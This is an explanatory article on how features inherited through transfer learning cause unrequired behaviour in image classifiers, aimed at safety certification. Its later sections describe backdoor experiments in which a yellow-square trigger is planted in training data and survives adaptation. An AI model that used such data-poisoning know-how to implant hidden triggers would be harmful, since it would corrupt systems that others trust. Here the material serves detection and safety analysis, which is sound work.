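# Residual behaviour from transfer learning in neural networks, and why requirements-based tests can miss it

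## What is residual behaviour from transfer learning?

Transfer learning adapts a neural network already trained on one task (the source task) to another (the target task). The original network is called the source model. After adaptation, the network can still respond to patterns that mattered only for the source task, and these responses can change its output. A change that serves no requirement of the target task is called residual behaviour.

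Residual behaviour matters particularly to engineers who build safety-critical systems, because they must show that a system does its job and does nothing else. In *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, a talk on airborne software, Cofer says that showing the absence of unintended behaviour is an important objective of certification. This is harder to show for a network built on someone else's source model, because some of its behaviour may come from data that the adapting team did not choose and may never have seen.

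### Weights, layers and features

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of examples as closely as possible. The network computes its outputs in layers. In an image classifier, the first layer computes weighted sums of the pixel values and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. The next layer does the same with the results, and so on. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network labels the image with the highest-scoring class.

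A feature is a pattern in the input that some unit or direction inside the network responds to. A unit is a single value that a layer computes, and a direction is a weighted combination of several such values. Features form during training, rather than being programmed, because responding to them lowers the error on the training examples. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, writes in a concept paper on machine learning that early layers usually detect edges, colours and variations of intensity, which may not be specific to any one task, while the final layers learn what is specific to the task at hand.

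It helps to split a classifier in two. Let $h(x)$ be the list of values that the second-to-last layer computes for a picture $x$. The score for class $c$ is then

$$s_c(x) = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c$$

where $w_c$ holds one weight for each entry of $h(x)$ and $b_c$ is a constant. Whatever information the last layer gets about the picture is in $h(x)$. The last layer only sets how much each entry counts for or against each class.

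### Why developers start from a trained network, and how they adapt it

The most common reason for using transfer learning is a shortage of data. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, describe a researcher with a small, carefully cleaned set of animal photographs, too few to train an accurate network from scratch. Real datasets can be just as small. Oxford 102 Flowers, one of the standard datasets in their experiments, has 2,040 training pictures for 102 classes, or 20 per class. ImageNet, the usual source dataset for image classifiers, has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

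The gain from pre-training can be very large. In *ModelDiff*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) trained networks of the same design on Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs labelled "landbird" or "waterbird". Average accuracy was 89.1% with ImageNet pre-training and 63.9% without. The gain depends on the dataset. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that networks with random starting weights were not competitive on Waterbirds or FMOW, another image dataset, but trailed by much less on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

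Another motive EASA mentions is that developers expect the source model's good performance on its original task to carry over. That expectation may be reasonable, but things other than the performance they want can carry over too.

Developers adapt a source model in one of two basic ways. Fixed-feature transfer retrains only the last layer and freezes all the others. Salman and colleagues remove the source model's last layer, put in a new one with random weights and one output for each target class, and train only that. In terms of the formula above, training fits new $w_c$ and $b_c$ while the weights that compute $h(x)$ stay as they were. Full fine-tuning freezes nothing, so every weight in the network may change. There are intermediate recipes too, and EASA describes freezing the early layers alone as the general habit. (Its text says that developers freeze the "hyperparameters" of those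 layers, but the method it gives, setting the gradients to zero, freezes weights.)

Full fine-tuning allows every weight to change, but it does not guarantee which weights will change or by how much.

### An invented example: the taxiway classifier

Suppose a manufacturer wants a neural network to classify images from an aircraft's camera of the taxiway ahead as sign, vehicle or clear. The manufacturer has 6,000 labelled pictures, all from open taxiways in the middle of large airports. That is too few to train a network from scratch, so its engineers download one trained on ImageNet, replace the 1,000-class output layer with a three-class one, and fine-tune every weight. The fine-tuned network does very well on the test pictures.

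ImageNet has a "chainlink fence" class, and the source model has a feature that responds to diamond mesh. None of the 6,000 taxiway pictures contain mesh. Later, at a smaller airport, a perimeter fence casts a shadow across an empty taxiway, and the classifier outputs "vehicle".

The mesh was chosen because Salman and colleagues observed a reaction to chain-like patterns in real ImageNet networks and in networks adapted from them.

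The mesh feature is a retained feature, meaning one that the network learned in pre-training and that the adapted network still represents, whether or not it affects the output. Suppose entry $k$ of $h(x)$ is the mesh detector and the shadow raises it by an amount $a$. The score of each class then changes by $a$ times that class's weight on entry $k$. If the three weights are equal, all three scores change by the same amount, and neither the label nor the class probabilities change, because both depend only on the differences between scores. An engineer who looked inside the network could still find the feature. If the weight for "vehicle" is larger than the other two, the same shadow pushes the output towards "vehicle".

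Residual behaviour is therefore narrower than feature retention. It is output of the adapted network that a retained feature causes and that serves no requirement of the target task. Edge detectors inherited from ImageNet affect almost every output of the taxiway classifier, but their effect is not residual because the classifier could not find a sign without them. The mesh detector would stop being a source of residual behaviour if the manufacturer added a requirement to recognise fences and the detector helped to meet it.

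### Requirements and the operational design domain

A requirement is a written statement of what a system must do or a condition it must meet, such as "report a vehicle standing on the taxiway within 100 metres". In requirements-based testing, engineers derive each test case from a requirement and check whether the system meets that requirement. An unintended function is anything the system does that its requirements do not include.

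EASA's glossary defines a related term, "unintended behaviour", as unexpected operation contrary to the intended functionality, but residual behaviour does not always meet this definition. If a real vehicle stands in the mesh shadow and the shadow raises the classifier's confidence in "vehicle" from 90% to 93%, the effect is not contrary to the intended function. It is still an unintended function, because no requirement specifies that the classifier should react to the shadow. The same feature produced the false alarm on the empty taxiway, so residual behaviour that is harmless in one image can be dangerous in another.

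Cofer explains that engineers can trace unintended behaviour in conventional software to an identifiable part of its structure, such as particular lines of code. In machine learning, unintended behaviour may emerge from the training data. With transfer learning, that data also includes the source dataset, and some large source datasets are proprietary.

Requirements also specify where the system has to work. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, stated as parameters and ranges, under which a component is designed to work. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, treats the ODD as a product of the requirements. Engineers specify the operating conditions of the whole aircraft system, then allocate and refine them for each component, down to the machine-learning model.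 The parameters typically cover the environment (weather, brightness, contrast, blur), the operation (altitude, speed, angles) and the health of the system (which failures it must tolerate). For the taxiway classifier, the ODD might specify daylight above some level of illumination, visibility of at least 800 metres, no snow on the ground, and a taxi speed of up to 30 knots.

An unwanted reaction to mesh can then arise in two situations. In the first, the input lies outside the ODD. For example, the fence shadow might fall at night, under floodlights too weak to meet the illumination limit. The designers never promised a correct answer there, and a monitor that compares measured brightness with the stated range can flag the picture before anybody relies on the label. In the second, the input lies inside the ODD but contains something that no ODD parameter describes. With the morning shadow,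 illumination, visibility, ground condition and speed are all in range, and a monitor has no "mesh" parameter to check.

Kaakai and colleagues name these categories of data, and EASA's glossary uses the same terms. An outlier is a data point outside the ODD. A novelty is a point that falls inside the ODD as specified, but would fall outside it if the ODD were better described with at least one more parameter. Their example is a take-off envelope with airspeeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet is an outlier. Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet is inside the envelope, but in the example it produces the response that belongs to Mach 0.225, and they count it as a novelty.

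The fence shadow does not fit "novelty" perfectly. The definition assumes that a complete description would have excluded the point, but airports have fences, and the manufacturer presumably wants its classifier to work near them. A better ODD for the taxiway system would probably include mesh shadows explicitly, and the training data would then have to include them too. Whether the ODD should exclude a property of the input or include it, the problem starts when nobody thinks to write that property down.

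### A causal test for inheritance

If the classifier mislabels a picture of a fence shadow, the error might come from pre-training or from the 6,000 taxiway pictures, perhaps because baggage trailers in them had slatted sides. To separate the two explanations, engineers need a from-scratch control, which is a network of the same design trained only on the target data. If the reaction appears in the adapted network but not in the control, pre-training is responsible. Salman and colleagues also look for the reaction in the source model.

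Shah and colleagues give the comparison a general form. Take a transformation $F$ that adds the suspect pattern to a picture, and let $L(x,c)$ be the loss of a trained network on picture $x$ for class $c$, that is, a measure of how far its output is from that class. The effect of the pattern is the average change

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\,[\,L(F(x),c) - L(x,c)\,]$$

over many pictures and many training runs. $F$ distinguishes two ways of training if $\Delta$ is large for networks trained in one way and near zero for networks trained in the other, with thresholds to fix what counts as large and as near zero. The average over runs is there because two networks trained by the same recipe, with different random starting weights, can differ in their quirks. For the taxiway system, the engineers would train several adapted networks and several controls, paste the same mesh shadow into the same pictures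 of clear taxiway, and compare the average movement towards "vehicle".

On Waterbirds, this method showed that pre-training had introduced one misleading cue and suppressed another. Pasting a human face into the background raised confidence in "landbird" by up to 4 percentage points in the pre-trained networks and had no significant effect on the from-scratch ones. Adding a small yellow patch raised confidence in "landbird" by 12 points in the from-scratch networks and lowered it in the pre-trained ones. A team that examined only the pre-trained networks could not have known which of their behaviours came from ImageNet.

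The face cue also differs from the taxiway mesh in what the target data contributed. ImageNet has no "landbird" label. The landbird pictures that led Shah and colleagues to the cue had faces in their backgrounds, so the target data probably supplied the link between faces and landbirds, while pre-training supplied a feature that detects faces. The target data in the taxiway case contain no mesh, so they could not have supplied a similar link. Both cases count as residual behaviour under the definition because a retained feature causes output that nobody required.

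This control is weakest where transfer learning is most useful. The Waterbirds networks trained from scratch were right 63.9% of the time. A network that poor may ignore faces because it has learned little of anything, so it provides weak evidence of how a competent network without pre-training would behave. One remedy is to pre-train a second source model on data without the suspect pattern, adapt it in the same way, and use it as the control. Salman and colleagues could do this because they had planted some of the patterns themselves, but a manufacturer that downloads a finished network usually cannot.

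### Neighbouring problems and other names

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of ability on an old task when a network trains on a new one. A network that has forgotten its source task can still show residual behaviour from it. For example, the taxiway classifier cannot name a chain-link fence, because the engineers removed the output that did so, yet it still reacts to mesh.

*Residual Feature Integration is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer* (Xu, Nakada and colleagues, 2025) defines negative transfer as the case where transferred knowledge makes performance worse than training on the target data from scratch. Residual behaviour can occur without any loss of accuracy. On Waterbirds, pre-training raised accuracy by about 25 points but also carried over the face cue, so a developer who checked only for negative transfer would have judged it a success.

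Ordinary failure on unfamiliar inputs is the hardest of the three to tell apart from residual behaviour, because a single error looks the same in both cases. Any network can fail on inputs unlike its training data, which Cofer says may produce novel activations and, in turn, unexpected and potentially dangerous outputs. A taxiway classifier trained from scratch was not trained on mesh either, and it too might mislabel the shadow. If adapted networks and controls fail equally often and in the same direction, there is no reason to attribute the errors to inheritance. Evidence of inheritance would be a difference between them, preferably a consistent bias towards one class that the controls lack. This difference can be one of degree, with some reaction in the controls and a stronger one in the adapted networks.

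The literature has no settled term for residual behaviour. Salman and colleagues write of "bias transfer", where a bias is an undesirable sensitivity of the source model that persists after adaptation. "Defect inheritance" is a related term that emphasises faults passed from one model to the next. EASA writes of the "unused functions" of a reused model, which it wants developers to analyse and deactivate, though a mesh detector in a shared layer is much less distinct than the word "function" suggests.

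The word "residual" can also be confusing because it has other meanings in machine learning. Many image networks, including the ResNet designs that both Salman and Shah used, contain residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. These connections make deep networks easier to train and are unrelated to residual behaviour. Xu and colleagues use "residual" for the part of the target task that the source model's features fail to capture, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning here.

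## Why does fine-tuning leave old features in place?

Fine-tuning changes a weight when the change lowers the error on the target examples. If none of them contains the pattern a feature responds to, altering the feature does not directly lower that error. For a single-layer classifier, a few lines of algebra prove this exactly. For a deep network it is only a tendency, and researchers have had to measure its strength.

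### The linear case

Salman and colleagues start from a classifier with one weight per input coordinate. Its score is $w \cdot x$, and it picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Fine-tuning begins at the source weights $w_{src}$. At each step it takes a target example $x_i$ with label $y_i$ (0 or 1), computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. For the logistic loss, the usual choice for two classes, the gradient is

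$$\nabla \ell_w(x_i, y_i) = (\sigma(w \cdot x_i) - y_i)\, x_i$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, so the bracket is a single number that measures how wrong the prediction is. The gradient is therefore the input $x_i$ multiplied by a number. (Salman and colleagues describe the training as minimising squared loss but print the logistic gradient. Squared loss also gives a multiple of $x_i$, so the slip does no harm.)

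After any number of steps, the weights are the source weights plus some multiple of each target input:

$$w = w_{src} + \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

If a direction $v$ is at right angles to every target input, then $v \cdot x_i = 0$ for all of them. The sum therefore contributes nothing in that direction, and $w \cdot v = w_{src} \cdot v$. The classifier's sensitivity to $v$ does not change, however long the fine-tuning runs.

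Suppose the third coordinate of a three-coordinate input measures how much mesh is in the picture. The source weights are (2, 0, 3), and every target input has a third coordinate of zero. Fine-tuning changes the weights to, say, (1.5, −1, 3). The input (−2, 0, 0) scores 1.5 × (−2) = −3, which puts it in the negative class. Adding 1.5 units of mesh gives the input (−2, 0, 1.5), which scores −3 + 3 × 1.5 = +1.5 and is therefore in the positive class. This change comes entirely from the third weight, which fine-tuning left at 3. Tests on more target data would not have exposed it, because when the third coordinate is zero, the classifier produces the same scores whether the third weight is 3, 0 or −50.

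A from-scratch control that starts with all its weights at zero ends with a third weight of zero, so mesh has no effect on it. A control that starts from small random weights keeps its random third weight, for the same reason that the adapted classifier keeps its 3. Averaging over several controls helps here too, because their random weights differ in sign from run to run and tend to cancel, while the inherited weight is the same every time.

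The algebra applies when the target examples leave some direction of the input space unused, which is certain if there are fewer examples than input coordinates. Pictures easily meet this condition because they have so many coordinates. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The 6,000 pictures in the invented taxiway dataset can span at most 6,000 directions, so a linear classifier fine-tuned on them would keep its source weights in at least 144,528 others. A real mesh shadow would lie only partly in those unchanged directions, because some of its light and dark resembles patterns in ordinary taxiway pictures. Fine-tuning can change the response to that part of the shadow but not to the rest.

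Most refinements used in practical training make little difference here. Momentum averages recent gradients, so its updates are still combinations of target inputs. The popular optimizer Adam rescales each coordinate separately, which can move the weights somewhat outside the span of those inputs, but it never changes a weight whose gradient is always exactly zero.

Weight decay is the exception. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, whether or not the examples give any reason to. With a step size of 0.01 and a decay strength of 0.0005, each step multiplies the third weight by 1 − 0.01 × 0.0005 = 0.999995, and after 10,000 steps

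$$0.999995^{10{,}000} \approx 0.951$$

The unused weight has fallen from 3 to roughly 2.85, so about 95% of it is left. If the other two weights are unchanged, the input with mesh still scores about +1.3. The class flips back only when the unused weight drops below 2, which takes about 81,000 steps. A decay strength of 0.1 would eliminate the weight within 10,000 steps, but it would shrink the pre-trained weights that made the source model useful just as strongly.

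### From one layer to a deep network

In the linear classifier, the number 3 is both the mesh detector and the detector's effect on the output. A second layer separates the two. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyse a network that computes $f(x) = v \cdot Bx$, where the matrix $B$ turns the input into features and $v$ is the last layer. For a single example with squared loss, the gradient for $B$ is

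$$\nabla_B = 2\,(v \cdot Bx - y)\; v\, x^\top$$

Each row of $B$ again moves by a multiple of the input, so if $u$ is at right angles to all the target inputs, the features $Bu$ stay as pre-training left them. But the output for $u$ is $v \cdot Bu$, and $v$ changes. Ordinary transfer learning replaces it with a new layer. In this model, the effect of the unchanged features on the output may therefore grow, shrink or change sign.

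Kumar and colleagues were concerned with the loss of useful features rather than the survival of unwanted ones. Fine-tuning updates the features of inputs that resemble the target data but not those of other inputs, and the last layer then fits only the updated features. On data like the training data, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy, against 82.9% for fixed-feature transfer. On ten shifted datasets, it averaged 59.3%, against 66.2% for fixed-feature transfer. This uneven updating also leaves unwanted features in place on unfamiliar inputs.

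How much of this carries over to a deep network depends first on which layers fine-tuning can change. In a frozen layer the result holds exactly, because the weights are fixed. In the other layers, the gradient still has an error part and an input part, but the input is now the list of values from the layer below. A direction is unused only if it is missing from those values for every target picture, and the early layers may have no such direction. An image network applies the same small filters at every position in the picture. A filter in the first layer of a standard ResNet covers 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, or 147 values, and even a few hundred photographs contain patches that vary in all 147 directions. Fine-tuning can therefore change these filters in any direction. A mesh detector in a higher layer is built on these filters, so it can shift when they do, even if no target picture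 contains mesh.

Higher layers still have some protection from change. The standard unit outputs zero when its input is negative, and it then passes no gradient back. In the simplest designs, a mesh detector that outputs zero on every target picture therefore keeps its incoming weights, except for changes from weight decay. Its inputs can still drift.

Whether old features survive in a deep network, then, depends on the total distance that training moves the shared weights. Developers commonly fine-tune with small step sizes and short training, which both limit this distance. The gradient also shrinks with the error, which soon approaches zero as a pre-trained network fits the target examples. All the weights then change more slowly, including those of features that the new task does not need.

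Kumar and colleagues tested this by fitting the last layer first, with everything else frozen, and then fine-tuning the whole network, so that little error was left to pass down to the earlier layers. On a dataset of 17 animal categories, they measured how far the features of each picture moved. With ordinary fine-tuning, the average distance was 0.0188 for the kinds of animal in the training set and 0.0167 for unfamiliar kinds. With the last layer fitted first, the distances were 0.0011 and 0.0009, between a fifteenth and a twentieth as large.

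The same measurements show that the linear theory fits a real network only loosely. Features of unfamiliar animals moved 89% as far as those of familiar ones, whereas the theory predicts much less movement in unseen directions. However, the two groups of animals were similar. The unfamiliar pictures included brown bears and polar bears, which share most of their low-level patterns with the black bears and sloth bears used in training. A pattern with no counterpart in the target data might well move less.

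Fitting the last layer first also raised accuracy on the shifted datasets to 68.9%. Developers who use this method for its accuracy will probably keep the source model's unwanted features along with the useful ones.

### How far fine-tuning moves a real network

Direct measurements suggest that a fine-tuned network is usually an adjusted version of its source model rather than a new solution. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned networks pre-trained on ImageNet using photographs, clip art, quick sketches and chest X-rays, and trained others on the same data from random weights. They measured the straight-line distance between networks, treating each weight as a coordinate.

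| Target data | Fine-tuned network to source model | From-scratch network to source model |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 165 | 797 |
| Clip art | 157 | 812 |
| Quick sketches | 195 | 785 |
| Chest X-rays | 237 | 598 |

They also blended the weights of two networks fine-tuned from the same source model, in varying proportions. Accuracy held up at every proportion, so both networks lay in the same "basin", a connected region of weights with low loss. Accuracy collapsed at intermediate proportions when the two networks had been trained from scratch. The fine-tuned pairs also shared more mistakes on the target data than the pairs trained from scratch.

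Networks with similar weights can still have different features, and many features did seem to differ on the X-rays. Neyshabur and colleagues compared layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is 1 when two layers respond to a set of pictures in the same way, up to rotation and scale, and near 0 when their responses are unrelated. The fine-tuned network's score against its source model was 0.62 at the first layer, 0.29 in the middle and 0.05 in the last block. Its last block was slightly more similar to that of a network trained from scratch, with a score of 0.08.

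This gradient from input to output fits an older finding that early layers transfer to new tasks better than later ones. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues split ImageNet at random into two halves of 500 classes, trained an eight-layer network on one half, and copied its first few layers into a new network for the other half. When they froze the copied layers, the first two worked almost perfectly for the new classes, while layers four to seven reduced accuracy. In layers six and seven, this was mainly because the features were specific to the old classes. Fine-tuning has little to correct in a general edge detector, compared with a detector for one breed of dog. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) cites the same pattern in transformers, the design behind language models, where early layers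 stay fairly stable and later ones change more. It adds that few studies have followed individual features through fine-tuning.

Yosinski and colleagues also let every layer learn. After 450,000 steps of fine-tuning on the second half, the networks that had started from the first half were still more accurate than networks trained on the second half alone, by 1.6% on average and by 2.1% when at least five layers had been copied. Extra training time did not explain the difference, because control networks trained for just as long on the second half alone gained less. They wrote that the effects of the first half "still linger". Scarce data cannot explain this, since the second half held about 645,000 pictures. But the two halves were similar, each with six or seven kinds of cat on average, so whatever persisted was probably useful in both. The experiment does not show that a feature with no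 role in the new task lasts as long.

*Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025) reports on a ResNet-18 pre-trained on line drawings and then fine-tuned on natural images. On 500 test images, its last layer concentrated its activity in fewer channels than the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained without the drawings. In this case, pre-training still affected how activity was distributed across the whole layer after fine-tuning.

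*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) presents a way to fine-tune CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, while penalising the addition or removal of features. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that breaks a layer's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The adapted model kept most of its old features and gave more weight to those relevant to the task. This shows that a network can adapt largely by strengthening or weakening old features, but it isn't evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, because the penalty was designed to produce this result.

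### What a lost task leaves behind

A network can fail a test on its old task even though it still holds the information needed for that task. Davari and colleagues (2022) give a simple example in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*. If the features entering the old task's output layer are shuffled, accuracy collapses because each weight now multiplies the wrong feature, yet all the information is still there. The taxiway classifier is a more extreme case, because its engineers removed the old output layer.

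Davari and colleagues used linear probes instead. They froze the network after it had trained on a new task, fitted a fresh linear classifier to its internal values using data from the old task, and tested how well that classifier did. They split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into two tasks. When a ResNet trained on one task and then on the other, its accuracy on the first fell from about 85% to 64%. A new probe on the last block lost only 5.7 points. The results by block, alongside CKA scores that they took from an earlier study of the same set-up, were:

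| Block, from input to output | Probe accuracy before second task | Probe accuracy after | CKA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.5% | 64.6% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 68.2% | 69.5% | 0.93 |
| 2 | 71.6% | 71.3% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 77.6% | 76.5% | 0.78 |
| 4 | 80.1% | 79.0% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 85.8% | 80.1% | 0.22 |

In block 4, the similarity score fell to 0.31 while the probe lost about one point. Fine-tuning can thus thoroughly rearrange a layer's features and still preserve nearly all the information needed for the old task. Neyshabur and colleagues found a similarity score of 0.05 in the last block of their X-ray network, which shows that the layer had changed a great deal but not how much of the old information it had lost.

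The earlier study, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), also fitted a linear readout to the network's internal activity after forgetting. The readout was only about a percentage point less accurate than the network had been before forgetting, and it had come to rely more on the earlier layers.

Davari and colleagues found the same gap in a more typical transfer setting. They trained a network on ImageNet and then on indoor scenes, birds and flowers in turn, without trying to prevent forgetting. Its ImageNet accuracy fell heavily when measured with the original output layer, but much less when measured with a new probe. In a sequence of ten tasks made from CIFAR-100, accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, while a probe still reached 64.8%. Accuracy for a network four times as wide fell to a similar 21.2%, but its probe reached 70.5%. Larger networks may therefore keep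 more of the old task even when their accuracy on the ordinary test is about the same.

*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), by the independent researchers Trivedi and Melwani, reports a sharper version of this result, also using CIFAR-100 divided into ten tasks. Their ResNet-18 classified 54.8% of the first task's pictures correctly after training on that task, and none after training on the tenth. Guessing among the first task's ten classes would give 10%, so a score of zero suggests that the output layer had stopped choosing those classes. The accuracy of a probe on the last block fell only from 61.6% to 46.8%. When Trivedi and Melwani froze the network and trained a new output layer, it recovered 41.5% accuracy.

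A network can also retain information about a class after a deliberate attempt to remove it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examines "unlearning" methods, which aim to make a trained network forget a chosen class. Three of them reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class to 0%, but linear probes still recovered the class with 70% to 83% accuracy.

None of these figures measures inheritance by itself. A probe is a newly trained classifier, and it can recognise old classes by combining general-purpose features that the network would have learned from any photographs. Trivedi and Melwani's own results suggest this. In the first two blocks of their network, probes for the first task did slightly better after the other nine tasks than before them, rising from 64.5% to 66.7% in the first block. Training on other classes cannot have added memories of the old ones, so it must have improved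 features that serve both. The missing control is a network trained only on the other nine tasks and probed for the first. If it reached 45%, training on the first task would have contributed almost nothing to the 46.8%. Trivedi and Melwani cite a warning from van de Ven and colleagues that a successful probe does not straightforwardly show that knowledge of a task remains. They answer it with the retrained output layer, but that layer is also a new linear classifier, so the same objection applies.

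*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter design. Its data follow known rules, and fine-tuning deletes some of them. It fits the probe only on cases that use the kept rules and tests it on cases that use the deleted ones. Because the probe is fitted without any examples of the deleted rules, it can succeed only if the network still represents them in the same form as the kept ones. An image version might fit a probe for "fence-like texture" on brickwork and tiles from the target data and test it on mesh.

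### A text detector in a chest X-ray classifier

Probes test whether a whole layer contains enough information for a task, but the taxiway example concerns one specific feature. The closest published inspection of individual features is in *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022). *DORA* generates synthetic images that excite each unit as strongly as possible, compares how the units respond to one another's images, and flags units that behave unlike the rest of the layer. It doesn't need the training data, so it can be used on a downloaded network.

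In a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet, the method flagged two units that seemed to respond to writing. Both were in the 1,024-unit layer just before the output. Unit 427 reacted to Latin text and unit 768 to Chinese characters. ImageNet has no class for text watermarks, but some of its photographs carry them. To check what the units detected, Bykov and colleagues pasted random characters onto copies of ordinary pictures and measured how well each unit's activity distinguished the copies from the originals. They report this as an AUC, the probability that the unit responds more strongly to a random picture with text than to a random one without. A detector no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

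They then fine-tuned the network on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, with every weight free to change. Unit 427's score fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Unit 768 behaved similarly, and both still stood out from the rest of the layer.

Neyshabur and colleagues also used CheXpert, and found a similarity of only 0.05 in the last block. Even without the difference in network design, the two results would be compatible, because a similarity score summarises a whole layer and one unit in a thousand hardly affects it. An engineer relying on that score would have concluded that the old features were gone.

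The Latin detector, unit 427, is weaker evidence that a useless feature can survive fine-tuning than the Chinese detector, unit 768. Chest X-rays often have letters on them, such as an "L" or "R" to mark the side of the body, so fine-tuning may have kept unit 427 active and perhaps given it a use. Chinese characters are much less likely in X-rays from an American hospital. However, their strokes partly resemble Latin ones, and Bykov and colleagues describe the result for unit 768 only as similar. The experiment also covers only one network and one target task.

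### Why a feature can be present and unused

Bykov and colleagues conclude that the "Clever Hans effect" persisted after fine-tuning. In machine learning, this means getting answers from an irrelevant cue, and it is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. However, they showed only that a unit in the X-ray network still responds to text. They did not test whether text on an X-ray changes the diagnosis.

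Whether a feature affects the output depends on the weights after it. For example, the taxiway classifier's mesh detector cannot change the label while its weights to the three classes are equal. Other units may also respond to the same pattern and cancel the feature's effect. If the feature is in an earlier layer, its effect can disappear at more points before the output.

These weights belong to the new last layer, which starts from random values, so it is worth asking how a detector nobody needs would acquire unequal ones. For the usual classification loss, the gradient for $w_{ck}$, the weight that connects unit $k$ to class $c$, is

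$$(p_c - y_c)\, h_k(x)$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$, $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $h_k(x)$ is the activity of the unit. Suppose the taxiway network's mesh detector is exactly zero on all 6,000 training pictures. Then every one of these gradients is zero, and the detector keeps its random starting weights. Mesh will push the output somewhat, in a direction that depends on the random start and changes from one training run to the next.

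Suppose instead that the detector responds faintly to the slatted sides of baggage trailers. Its activity is now correlated with the label "vehicle", so training tends to raise that weight. A real mesh shadow then excites the detector many times more strongly than any trailer did, and pushes the output towards "vehicle" in run after run. The face cue on Waterbirds probably arose in the same way. This second mechanism is more worrying for an engineer, because the faint response also helps the classifier on its own test set, so the accuracy figures would give no reason to remove it.

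AUCs and probes can't tell these cases apart, because both measure only internal values. Testing the X-ray network would require pasting text onto X-rays and comparing the results with controls, as for the taxiway shadow. Repeating the measurement with unit 427 held at its average value would then show how much of any change in the output passes through that unit. Salman and colleagues ran the pasting test on image classifiers.

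## Do retained features change what the adapted network does?

Retained features can change what the adapted network does. In several controlled experiments on image classifiers, patterns that mattered only to the source task changed the adapted network's answers. The cause is clearest where the experimenters planted the pattern, because they could also train an otherwise similar source model without it. Experiments on patterns already present in an ordinary dataset are harder to interpret but closer to the taxiway problem.

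### A sticker on Swedish traffic signs

In an early security experiment, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) tested whether a backdoor in a published network would survive after somebody else adapted it. A backdoor is a hidden response to a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The source model recognised three classes of American road signs (stop, speed limit and warning), and its trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. Without the square, the network classified 86.4% of signs correctly, compared with 90.0% for one trained without the backdoor. With the square, it classified 1.3% correctly.

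Gu and colleagues then adapted this network to Swedish signs, which they sorted into five classes. They kept the convolutional layers, which extract features from the picture, and retrained the three layers above them from scratch on Swedish pictures without any yellow squares. This falls between fixed-feature transfer and full fine-tuning, since three layers were new rather than one. They adapted the honest American network in the same way as a control. Adding the square changed the accuracy of the two Swedish networks by these amounts, in percentage points:

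| Swedish sign class | Honest source | Backdoored source | Extra loss with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.4 | −11.6 | 14.0 |
| Mandatory | −4.8 | −22.3 | 17.5 |
| Prohibitory | −4.3 | −8.3 | 4.0 |
| Warning | −17.3 | −22.6 | 5.3 |
| Other | −2.4 | −17.2 | 14.8 |
| Average | −2.5 | −13.3 | 10.8 |

With the square added, average accuracy fell from 74.9% to 61.6% in the network with the backdoored source, and from 72.7% to 70.2% in the control. The backdoor explains the 10.8-point difference between the two drops. The control matters most for warning signs, where the square lowered accuracy by 22.6 points in the backdoored network and by 17.3 points in the control, so most of the drop would have happened without a backdoor. An engineer who tested only the backdoored network would have attributed the whole drop to inheritance.

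A developer choosing between the two networks by their accuracy on ordinary Swedish signs would have picked the backdoored one, at 74.9% against 72.7%.

Adaptation also made the response much weaker. The American network failed on almost every sign with a square, while the Swedish network adapted from it still classified most of them correctly. The mechanism in the previous section would explain this. Gu and colleagues found three groups of units in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the square was present, and the same units responded to it in the Swedish network. These units were presumably inactive on the Swedish training pictures, so their connections to the output would have come mainly from the new layers' random starting weights.

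When Gu and colleagues made these units respond more strongly, accuracy on Swedish signs with the square fell further, to 45.1% at one setting, while accuracy on ordinary signs fell to 68.3%. This is fairly good evidence that the errors passed through those units. The abstract's figure of a 25% average drop also seems to come from this strengthened version. The figures in the table are the relevant ones for the unmodified backdoor.

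### A yellow square on ImageNet dogs

Salman and colleagues tested many more target tasks. They added a yellow square to some of the photographs in ImageNet's 118 dog classes (out of 1,000) and left the labels unchanged, so the square became a cue for dogs. They trained one ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on this version of ImageNet and another on the clean version. They then adapted both to target datasets that contained no squares.

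Their measure was the attack success rate, a term from the backdoor literature:

$$\text{ASR}(C, T) = \Pr\,[\,C(T(x)) \neq y \mid C(x) = y\,]$$

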